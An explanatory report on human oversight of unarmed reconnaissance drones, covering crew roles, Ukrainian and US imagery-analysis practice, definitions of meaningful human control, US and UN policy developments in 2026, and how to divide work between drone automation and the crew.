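# Human Oversight of Reconnaissance Drones That Relay Imagery to Ground Operators

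## The aircraft, the crew and the path from camera to decision

A reconnaissance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries sensors and a radio but no weapon. Some fit in a backpack, and others have the wingspan of an airliner. Armies fly them over roads, villages and front lines, and border guards and disaster-relief agencies use them too. The drone sends pictures to people on the ground. Human oversight means that these people judge what the pictures show and decide whether anyone should act on it.

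People command the drone and receive its pictures through a ground control station, which may be a tablet or a room full of consoles. The pictures usually arrive as full-motion video, which is continuous video with data on where the aircraft was and where the camera pointed, so viewers can locate what they see on a map. A pilot flies the aircraft or supervises its autopilot, and a sensor operator points and adjusts the camera. An analyst interprets the imagery, sometimes from another continent. The commander decides how to respond to what the imagery is said to show. In a small unit, one soldier may do two or three of these jobs.

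### Following one observation

In March 2026 a Ukrainian drone pilot named Oleksiy steered toward a house near the Russian border and noticed something suspicious by a well. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It looks like animal tracks, but theoretically someone could have stopped there". An observation like this goes through much the same steps in any system.

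The path from camera to decision begins before take-off, when someone chooses the area, the hour and the sensor. The hour greatly affects what the crew can see. A project manager at TAF Industries, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that crews can study the ground closely by day, but that netting easily hides vehicles from them. At night they work only with thermal cameras, which lose most of the detail but show anything warm, such as a running engine or a dugout, in sharp contrast to the cold ground. Old tracks by a well would probably not show up.

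The video then travels over a radio link, which may deliver it late or in fragments. Jamming can cut the connection altogether, which operators call lost link. People decide less at this stage than at the others, but someone still has to judge whether the picture is good enough to work from or whether the aircraft should go closer and risk discovery.

At the ground control station, the sensor operator decides where to look, how long to stay and when to zoom. Nobody further along the chain can recover what the camera never pointed at. Oleksiy left the well for the time being to look at a nearby road, where a civilian car had reportedly just stopped for a few minutes beside a clump of trees.

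Interpreting imagery is a separate task from collecting it, even when one person does both. According to the TAF manager, experienced crews fly over one sector for months, and on each flight they mainly compare the ground with what the last flight recorded. They look for changes such as new vehicle tracks or a freshly dug trench. Oleksiy's brigade also looks for litter in the streets of abandoned villages and for small piles of wood in yards. The analyst has to judge how strongly each sign suggests that soldiers are present.

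The commander then chooses between doing nothing, looking again and acting. Oleksiy said only that his unit would later have to check the tracks by the well. If the unit had concluded that Russian soldiers were hiding there, the brigade would have responded faster. Indyukhova reports that it sends combat drones to a hideout as soon as it discovers one.

### How much a viewer can claim

Armies grade how much a viewer can claim to have seen in an image. NATO's glossary of terms (2017) uses *detection* for the discovery that something of possible military significance is present, such as a warm spot in a line of trees. *Recognition* means determining the nature of the object, and possibly its class or type, such as finding that the warm spot is a truck. In imagery interpretation, *identification* means telling objects apart within a class, such as finding that the truck is a model only one army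 drives, or that it belongs to the local grain merchant. Each grade needs a sharper picture than the one before it.

NATO uses "identification" in more than one sense. Outside imagery work, it also means characterising a detected thing accurately enough to support immediate decisions, including the use of weapons. An analyst who reports a truck as identified may mean only that it is a particular model, but a listener in a hurry may take the word as confirmation of a target. Even calling something hostile "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage" under NATO's definition. Deciding what to do about an object is a separate step from saying what it is, and a different person often makes that decision.

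### Two soldiers and a tablet

The shortest version of the chain has two people. *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) describes it in a fictional United Nations peace mission, developed at the Dutch research organisation TNO with people who had served on real missions. Two soldiers have one unarmed drone. It flies itself inside designated areas, plans its own route, circles a building to get several angles, and returns to its launch point if someone jams the radio. One soldier watches its output on a tablet running a decision support system, which is software that gathers and presents information to help a person decide. The system shows the drone's pictures beside information from outside databases. This soldier assesses the scene and proposes what to do. The other soldier leads the team, makes the decision and talks to headquarters.

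The operator sorts people into categories such as "enemy troops, threat" or "non-combatants, unimportant", which go well beyond identification. A camera may show that a man is carrying a shovel, but calling him unimportant is the operator's judgement, recorded as if it were a plain description.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how well such a pair performs. Its advantage is that the team leader is about a metre from the operator and can lean over, look at the screen and ask how sure he is. Its weakness is that the operator both searches and interprets, and there may be no other trained reader to disagree with him.

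### A large aircraft and distant analysts

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American aircraft, carries weapons, so it is not a reconnaissance drone as this report uses the term, but its surveillance flights show how long the path from camera to decision can be. It has infrared cameras, a daylight television camera and another that amplifies faint light. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a crew in the continental United States controls the entire mission over links that reach beyond the horizon. According to Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted crew member who operates the sensors, with a mission coordinator when required. Although the pilot commands the mission, someone in another country may decide what the imagery means for troops on the ground.

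Small crews near the runway handle take-off and landing, and the distant crew takes over by satellite. The video also goes to analysts at several sites, who pass anything noteworthy to the crew and the wider intelligence network. According to The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, one 24-hour patrol needed thirty people in the video crew alone.

The US Air Force long called the analysts' part of the work processing, exploitation and dissemination. Processing turns the raw feed into something a person can view, exploitation is working out what it shows, and dissemination sends the result to those who need it. Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* quotes an officer who called this "a very linear process" in which one person told the plane to fly and another looked at the picture. Analysts could use only the data from the aircraft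 they were assigned to, such as an MQ-9, even when public sources might hold the answer. Supervisors judged output by the number of products, and analysts spent hours on reports they believed someone would fit into a larger picture, which often did not happen.

The Air Force began to replace this arrangement in 2019 and completed the change in 2025. Mixed teams now start from a question and look for any source that can answer it, including satellites. They work in a network called the Distributed Common Ground System. According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025), some of its sites lead operations and combine several kinds of intelligence, while others deal mainly with intercepted signals. An operations centre coordinates their work daily with the people who use the results. The main sites date from 1994 to 2004 and include bases in Virginia, California,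 South Korea, Germany and Hawaii.

Carriere writes for the service that made the change and gives no figures on whether its reports have become more accurate, but the reasoning is sound. A second source can show an analyst that the video misled him, and the old rule required him to ignore such sources. A commander who receives a report from another continent still cannot see the analyst's face.

### A command post on the same stream

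Ukrainian drone crews, analysts and commanders view the same imagery from separate locations. The post that Indyukhova visited was in a basement a few kilometres from the front, where a battalion commander watched the drone images on monitors as they arrived. Illia Malko, a drone intelligence operator in the same brigade, says in CEPA's *The Heart of War* that live streams feed directly into Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield software, and that operators add targets to its map almost at once. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Its live-video component, Vezha ("tower"), began as a platform that a territorial defence battalion built for its own needs, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine later helped to develop a common version, according to the ministry's *The battlefield video analysis platform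 known as Vezha is now accessible*.

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes the routine in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator has thirty live feeds open. Detection software flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. A person reviews the detection, classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence supports (perhaps "howitzer", or just "car" or "unknown"), and publishes it to a layer of the shared map. The record includes the image, place, time, source and the reporter's name or handle. Anyone with permission can open the image and message the crew to ask whether the vehicle is still moving.

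He contrasts this with American practice, in which the crew watches the feed at its own station, reports the grid reference by voice or chat, and sends a screenshot to a staff section. One person enters the target in a command system, another develops it in an intelligence system, and a third types it into the artillery system. Each hand-off takes time and may lose context.

Sharing the video helps oversight because a second person can check it. The TAF manager says that when a tired operator misses something, analysts at the command post review the video and compare it with other intelligence. Andreasen, who wants the US Army to adopt Delta, bases his case more on speed. He cites an exercise in Germany in which a Ukrainian platoon-sized unit with drones stopped an American armoured brigade, but that result does not show how often the labels on the map were correct. A wrong label on a shared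 map reaches everyone as quickly as a right one, and Andreasen wants units to train with stale tracks, conflicting classifications and decoys.

### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe human control by the person's position relative to an automatic process. With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens until a person acts. The Vezha routine works this way, since a flagged vehicle stays off the shared map until someone has reviewed it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, as when an operator watches a drone fly its own circuit round a building and is ready to call it away.

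A drone flight can have a person in one loop and nobody in another, so "a human in the loop" means little until someone specifies which loop. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training tool made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but nobody is in the loop as the missile steers itself to the target. A reconnaissance flight has at least a flying loop, a searching loop and a reporting loop. A unit that promises "a human in the loop" may have a person approving every turn of the aircraft while software decides which short clips of the video anyone watches.

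Michael Carey, who works on AI governance, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop also requires a working communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Carey is writing about weapons, and a lost link is a much milder failure for an unarmed drone, which usually just stops reporting. But the point about attention applies fully to a person working through a queue of flagged vehicles, because one click sends a label to a whole brigade.

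### Why an unarmed drone still matters morally

Demands for human control typically concern weapons, so it is debatable whether they should cover unarmed drones, which cannot fire on anyone. Steen and colleagues give the main reason to care, which is that reconnaissance can be part of target acquisition, in which soldiers find and evaluate what they may later attack. An operator's classification may lead to a message to headquarters, which may then choose to use lethal force. The person who pulls the trigger may never have seen the video and so must rely on someone who did. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, American helicopters killed civilians, relying on reports from a drone crew that had watched them for hours. In Kabul in 2021, an American drone crew had the video in front of it when it fired, but the people watching had misread what they saw, and civilians died. The aircraft's presence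 can also do harm, since a drone flying low over a village may frighten people who cannot know that it carries only a camera.

The tracks by the well could have led to a wrong decision in three ways. The picture might have been too poor, through darkness, distance or a bad link, to tell a hoofprint from a bootprint, and a more skilled viewer at the command post would not have helped. The picture might have been clear but the crew misread it, because they were tired or because men who expect infiltrators tend to see them. Or Oleksiy might have had a clear picture, judged it fairly and reported "probably animal, possibly human", but somebody two steps away in the reporting chain acted as if he had said "human".

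## What counts as meaningful human control of an unarmed drone

Suppose that the tracks by the well had led to an attack, and that the people in the house had been a family sheltering from the cold. Everyone involved could truthfully have said that a human was in control. Oleksiy flew the drone, someone at the command post read his report, and a commander gave the order. The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to rule out this defence. The British campaign group Article 36 brought it into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and people have argued ever since about what "meaningful" adds.

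People have meaningful control when they have the information, time, ability and authority to make the decisions they answer for. This condenses several longer definitions that were written for weapons, some of which suit an unarmed drone better than others.

### The main definitions

In a 2015 primer for the think tank CNAS, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three requirements for meaningful human control of weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors must have trained its users, well enough for the control to work in practice.

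Because a reconnaissance drone is not a weapon, this covers it only indirectly, through the commander who relies on it. If an operator labels two warm spots "enemy position" after a glance, the commander who reads the label can be alert, well trained and acting in good faith, and still lack the knowledge of the target that Horowitz and Scharre require.

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, gave three reasons in 2019 for keeping a person in control: to stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, to have someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about human life. When one pilot does everything, that pilot fills all three roles. In a reconnaissance chain, the roles are divided among several people. The operator at the screen has the best chance of catching an error, the commander will be held responsible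 for it, and each may assume that the other has weighed the lives at stake.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also argued that rules on human control should tighten or loosen with the target, the place and the way the weapon works, rather than set one level for every weapon. This approach suits unarmed drones well. A drone may map flood damage in the morning and look for mortar crews in the afternoon with the same airframe and software, but the afternoon flight needs much stricter control.

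In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, shifted the emphasis away from the operator with two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The second, tracing, requires that its actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

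Neither condition requires flying the drone by hand. A drone that loses its radio link and flies home by a route its crew chose can meet both, because it does what the crew wanted and the crew understood that it would. A drone can also fail both under constant supervision. Suppose its detection software marks every person carrying something long and thin. The crew needs to tell fighters from farmers, but the software responds only to the object's shape. If the operator does not know this, and the programmer never learned that soldiers would treat a mark as a sign of hostility, nobody in the chain understood enough for the mistake to be traced to them. An investigator can contact whoever is named on the shared Delta map as having reported the sighting, but tracing also requires that this person knew how little the mark meant.

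Steen and colleagues take up Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of meaningful human control and add that control stops being meaningful when people have to micro-manage the system, as well as when they follow it unthinkingly. For a person to be responsible, they require information about the present situation and the outcomes the person could foresee, and control, meaning the freedom to interpret the system's output and use one's own judgement.

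For the operator of a reconnaissance drone, information has to include both what is in the picture and what somebody may do because of the report. The operator also needs enough time to look twice. Ability depends on training, a legible screen and not being exhausted. Definitions built around a pilot can take authority for granted because the pilot has it, but a drone operator may have the authority to report a truck and no authority to tell anyone to wait before acting on the report.

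### American rules stop at the weapon

The best-known government rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, explains the new text, the first major update since 2012, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

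US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its task within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to tell from the controls which actions are theirs and which the system will take. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

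None of this applies to an unarmed drone, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", and separately excludes any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The rules cover an aircraft with a camera, an autopilot and detection software if it carries a missile, but not if the missile is removed, although the operator sees the same picture and may be describing the same house to the same commander.

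Other American rules also apply to unarmed aircraft, but they are less strict. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, cover AI in general, including detection software on a reconnaissance drone. Staff must use judgement and care, remain responsible for the results, understand the technology well enough for the job, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

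Project teams do not always follow such guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The office questioned the officials in charge of ten AI projects, whose uses include identifying targets and processing surveillance. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets of responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. The office that teaches people about them had filled three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects, some at an early stage, are a small sample of more than three hundred and cannot give a reliable rate, but they do show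 that a system no weapons rule covers may have few safeguards even if it is called "responsible".

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions need a modest revision because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

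In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* still described the update as yet to be done. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so a reviewer can hold a system only to the 2023 text, which excludes unarmed platforms. The memorandum does not mention unarmed platforms, so it does not instruct the Pentagon to keep or drop the exclusion.

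Other parts of the memorandum cover AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and order a separate policy for AI in national security systems within the same 90 days. All such AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor how a system operates and to correct it as needed. Someone who watches a drone mislabel a row of houses and later switches the software off would meet that definition. The memorandum does not require that the person be able to tell from the screen that the labels were wrong.

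In April 2026, before the memorandum appeared, the Pentagon also approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. The text is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg saw it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. The doctrine describes present systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and it envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms of the previous section, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The same chapter raises the possibility that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

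How much human control is needed depends largely on which actions the software would initiate. If it sends an unarmed drone back to look at some tracks again, having a person watch is probably enough. If it proposes the house beside the tracks as a target, the person needs to see what the software saw. The only public version of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check which kind of action the drafters meant. Bloomberg also reports cautions in the text against relying too heavily on AI output and treating automation as a substitute for thinking. Commanders remain responsible. Asked about the story, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but he was describing the present, not the future covered by the disputed chapter.

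This doctrine treats reconnaissance drones as sources of data and suggests that AI may compare what several platforms collected to corroborate it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for something similar, such as an automatic check against public maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. That check would be a real safeguard if, for example, the map showed a school where an analyst had written "barracks". Comparing imagery from two drones is a weaker safeguard if the second crew flew because of the first crew's report and expected to find what it described.

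### What the Geneva talks could reach

International rules are also likely to stop short of unarmed drones. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the government experts who draft it will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding text outright.

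The instrument's definition of a weapon determines whether it could cover a drone that only observes. The expert group's draft of December 2025, CCW GGE (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A reconnaissance drone on its own does not meet this definition, since it has no weapon and cannot engage a target. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair had restored the word "identify" to the draft beside "select" and "engage". Restoring the word narrows the definition and does not extend it to drones that only observe, because a system must perform all three tasks to qualify.

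The word "components" in the draft definition can make an unarmed drone part of a covered system. For example, an unarmed drone might spot a vehicle, classify it with software, and send the coordinates straight to an attack drone that strikes with nobody in between. The two aircraft together meet the definition, with the unarmed one as a component. They would still meet it if a person had told them beforehand to look for tanks, because the draft covers systems whose target parameters were set by a person. But if a person between the two aircraft chooses the target, the pair no longer meets the definition, however little that person can see.

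The experts continued to revise the text after December. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026 and draft reports from July and September. But in a United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair still speaks of a system that identifies, selects and engages. He explains that a system fits this description if it picks its own objects from a class of targets. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries then agreed on the text. The text might therefore cover a reconnaissance drone that is part of an unbroken automatic chain. It is unlikely to cover the ordinary case, in which a person interprets the video and tells someone else.

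ICRC (2026), a working paper by the Red Cross committee, recommends that autonomous weapons never target people directly and attack only things that are military objectives by nature. A tank qualifies, but a farmhouse becomes a military objective only through what people do in it. This rule would make human decisions based on drone imagery more important, because people would still have to decide whether to attack each farmhouse, and in many units they would rely on a reconnaissance drone for information about it.

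### Do the rules belong only to force?

There is a respectable argument for exempting observation from requirements for meaningful human control. Looking at the wrong house does far less harm than firing at it, and the crew can look again. If every camera drone needed the signatures of three senior officials, units would have fewer drones and commanders would decide with less information. Exempting observation also keeps responsibility with one person. Whoever orders the attack must judge whether it is lawful, and spreading that duty across every operator and analyst might leave nobody feeling it strongly.

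*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case that tests this, although no drone misled anyone in it. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

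The case met all the argument's conditions. An experienced officer with the authority to decide made a conscious decision and answered for it afterwards. But he had no way to check the reports, and because they all agreed, he had no reason to try. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's terms, he could be held responsible and he acted as a moral agent, but he could not serve as a fail-safe. Ramos himself concludes that machines should inform the decision to use lethal force but not make it, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions between sources might have changed the outcome. This is one man's recollection of one night, and better reconnaissance might also have failed him. The 2010 killings in Uruzgan follow the same pattern, with a drone crew in place of the snipers.

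The argument also has a more recent weakness. It relies on a person deciding about force later, and the rules that would guarantee this are loosening. The April doctrine anticipates AI that acts while people monitor it. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, says that the American and Russian delegations in Geneva had several safeguards removed from the draft, including a requirement that a human verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. If nobody has to verify the target before a strike, the operator who first classified it may be the last person to check it.

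### Observation as part of the decision

Critics of the exclusion point to how units use unarmed drones. *Unarmed and Dangerous*, a report from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, describes their role in lethal operations, such as finding targets for weapons that others fire. Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argued in 2025 that how people work with AI systems shapes their decisions well before anyone fires. The think tank CSIS went furthest, arguing in 2026 that targeting software should count as part of the weapon.

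The CSIS proposal would require testers to try detection software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who uses nets and decoys. The software's screens would also have to meet the directive's demands for clarity. The proposal also fits units like Oleksiy's brigade, where there is little left to decide once somebody has called a house a hideout.

Influence alone is too broad a test, because weather forecasts, satellite pictures and tips from villagers also shape decisions about force, and nobody wants to regulate them as weapons. Ramos's snipers shaped his decision more than any software could have, and the remedy there would have been a way to check their reports.

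A narrower test would be whether someone is likely to act on the drone's output without checking it independently. A commander who can open the video, question the operator and send a second aircraft can treat a label as evidence for a decision. If the same label goes to an attack crew with two minutes and no access to the video, it largely determines their decision, so the person who wrote it should work under the conditions that Horowitz and Scharre set for someone using a weapon. The test depends on how the drone is used, so it does not cover a flood-mapping flight. It is also harder to administer than a rule about missiles, because a reviewer has to find out what happens to the reports, and that can change in a week.

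### Control as a matter of design

Steen and colleagues chose an unarmed drone partly because talk of lethal autonomous systems polarises discussion. They treat meaningful human control as something a designer builds into the teamwork between people and machine. They follow the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so giving the drone more tasks does not necessarily take control away from its crew. The drone can do a great deal by itself while its crew also controls a great deal, provided that people make the morally sensitive judgements and the machine does the repetitive work.

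Their scenario is the two-soldier peace mission from the previous section. A separatist group is terrorising the population, and the Security Council has authorised the mission to support the government. The law of armed conflict forbids force against anyone who is not fighting, or who has stopped because of injury, illness or surrender. The soldiers must therefore tell fighters from everyone else by what they see on the screen. The team then sketched four versions of the tablet's display, each based on a different theory of ethics. All four use the same photograph, so that only the information around it changes.

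The utilitarian version judges actions by their consequences. When the drone finds an object it cannot classify, the display shows what the object might mean as coloured bars, with a short green bar for benefits to local civilians and a long red one for danger to the mission's own troops. The operator can change the distance and time the calculation covers. The small setting covers less than a kilometre and less than an hour, while the large one covers up to 100 kilometres and 48 hours, with more uncertainty. Labels on the bars provide a lead for further investigation.

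This approach has the weaknesses that critics find in utilitarianism generally. Somebody has to decide how much civilian goodwill is worth one soldier's safety, and the two have no common unit. The choice of scope matters just as much. A well may look like a hiding place within the hour and like a village's water supply over two days, so an operator who never changes the setting leaves that judgement to the designer. Steen and colleagues also let the drone use a similar calculation to weigh up its own altitude, which they consider reasonable to delegate.

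The deontological version presents duties and rights instead of consequences. It shows soldiers a message with a rule that may apply, such as the duty to protect civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and a suggestion to consult a commander. The soldiers decide whether the rule is relevant and what it requires. Contacting the commander also leaves a record that an investigator can follow. But duties conflict, since soldiers have to obey orders and also use their own judgement, and a message that lists a second duty does not settle which one prevails. Soldiers might also learn to close the message unread if it appeared at every sighting.

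The version built on relational ethics, which starts from people's ties to one another, shows who is affected. If the building on the screen is a hospital, the tablet adds the manager's name and photograph and notes that the hospital also employs people and hands out food and water, so an operator can see that damage to it would affect many more people than its patients. However, a face and a name make a database entry more persuasive whether or not it is right. The manager's face in the sketch came from a website that generates pictures of people who do not exist. Steen and colleagues admit that correct information may be hard to get in a war and that fighters may pose as civilians.

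Virtue ethics concerns what a person of good character would do and how people acquire such a character. Here the tablet reminds the operator of qualities the moment may need, such as humility or courage, and gives an example to follow, "Lieutenant Jones in Peace Mission, 2018". Ideally the operator already knows the case from training. A soldier under fire is unlikely to read about it. Such cases would be more useful in a preflight briefing, or in a debriefing where the crew could compare what it reported with what was there.

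Steen and colleagues propose combining the four perspectives because each covers something the others leave out. They claim no more than that, and say nobody should build the sketches as drawn. They ask whether soldiers could use four perspectives during an operation, one after another or divided among the team, and who would decide which comes first.

No operator used any of the displays, so the study does not show whether the red and green bars lead to fewer wrong labels than a plain photograph, or how many seconds reading them adds. A richer display could even make people worse at the task if they read the bars instead of looking at the picture. A future trial could use the paper's sensible criterion that a display has failed if operators consistently follow it or consistently ignore it. The trial would have to include cases in which the system is wrong, because consistently following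 a system that is always right is not a failure.

Design also has a limit that the scenario doesn't show, because it puts the operator beside the leader who decides. When the commander is in another building, they may receive only one word, however good the operator's tablet is. Design can supply information and save time, but only the organisation can give an operator the authority to say "not yet".

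The three approaches address different parts of the problem, and a sound system needs something from each. One identifiable person should be accountable for any use of force. If that person will have to rely on someone else's classification without a chance to check it, whoever makes the classification needs the information, time, ability and authority to do it well. Well-designed displays and procedures provide much of this, along with training and staffing. Verdiesen and colleagues' 2021 framework for oversight of autonomous weapons would also require oversight before and after an operation, as well as during it.

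### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask these questions about any system, from two soldiers with a tablet to a network that spans continents. The reviewer should use the answer to the first question to decide how strict to be about the rest.

- What is the gravest thing anyone may do on the strength of this imagery? If the unit's answer is "nothing, it only observes", who receives the reports, and what did they do with the last ten?
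- Who turns a sighting into a label that others rely on? Can a label reach them before a person has looked at the image?
- Does the person who writes the label know what may follow from it?
- Can that person record "unknown" or "possibly", and does the commander receive the same words?
- How long does the person have for each decision on a busy night, and what happens to the items nobody gets to?
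- Can an operator tell the people downstream to wait? Has anyone done so, and how did the superiors react?
- What does the drone do without asking, including when the link fails, and would the crew have chosen the same?
- Who in the unit can describe the mistakes that the detection software typically makes?
- Before acting, can the commander open the original video or speak to the person who watched it?
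- When two reports agree, did the second observer already know what the first had reported?
- Which written rule requires any of this for an unarmed aircraft, and who checks that the unit follows it?
- If the decision turns out to be wrong, can an investigator establish who saw which image, at what time, and what they wrote about it?

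## Dividing the work between the drone and the crew

In the two-soldier peace mission, the drone plans its own route and a soldier classifies what it films, so no single level of autonomy describes how they share the work. A crew has to decide separately whether the drone may fly by itself, choose its route, point its camera, mark objects, follow them, send reports, and continue after losing its link. A crew can delegate too much of any of these tasks, and for most of them it can also delegate too little.

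### Why a single scale misleads

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 2, the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 one suggestion. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes the suggestion in time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. At level 8, it informs the person only on request, and at level 9, only when its program calls for it. At level 10, it acts and ignores the person. Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop.

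The two-soldier drone would be at about level 7 for its route, perhaps level 2 for classifying people, and level 1 for deciding what to do about them. The average, about 3, describes none of these tasks, so the scale works better when applied to one task at a time. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) notes that each task can have its own level. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues also split automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A reconnaissance drone can do most of the gathering while people do most of the analysis and all of the choosing.

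Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a system can have both high automation and high human control, and he draws the two as separate axes of a chart. The scale, even with stages, implies that more of one always means less of the other. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and almost no automation. A modern camera can be high on both, since it focuses by itself while the photographer chooses the picture.

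Designers can also go too far with either automation or human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single angle sensor. Boeing left the software out of the manual, and pilots had no training in switching it off. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent.

Neither axis, automation or human control, has a unit, so a manufacturer can rate almost any product high on both by adding an override button. But an operator who can override six functions while watching one screen doesn't really control all six. High automation and high control go together only where the operator has time to use the control, and automation helps most when it frees that time.

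### Function by function

*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of assistants in cars, lists traits a designer can check for each function, including safety risk, urgency, privacy, repetition and effort. For a reconnaissance crew, the designer also needs to check whether somebody can notice and undo a mistake before anyone relies on it.

Flying is the easiest function to delegate. Holding height in gusty wind is urgent and repetitive, and an autopilot does it better than a tired soldier. A pilot who does it by hand may miss someone leaving the house under watch. But an autopilot relies on readings that may be wrong, so the crew should check them first and keep the decision to take off. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, found an example. A widely used software library is supposed to report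 battery charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with one autopilot it returned 77 for a battery at 77%, so a rule that sends the drone home below 0.25 would never have triggered.

Software also plans routes well, but the route determines which areas go unseen. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator types one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A model picks points to inspect on an old aerial map, and software divides them among up to five drones. In simulation, one drone finished in about eight minutes, while photographing the whole map would have taken forty. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. In five of the eleven failures, the model had put no waypoint near the incident, so no drone went there. The danger is that the crew will assume an unsearched area is clear. The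 system shows the operator the waypoints before launch, and someone who knows the area could add a place the model missed, such as a barn. The study had no human participants, however, so it did not test whether operators would notice and correct such gaps.

Automation is useful for pointing the sensor because it doesn't tire. A programmed sweep covers every street at the same pace, while an operator may zoom in on a man with a shovel and lose sight of the rest of the village. But a sweep also moves on after two seconds from a doorway that deserved a minute. Judging how long to look depends on what the commander wants to know. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a team of exploring robots in which people choose the precise measuring spots, and a robot can suspend its mission while it waits for them.

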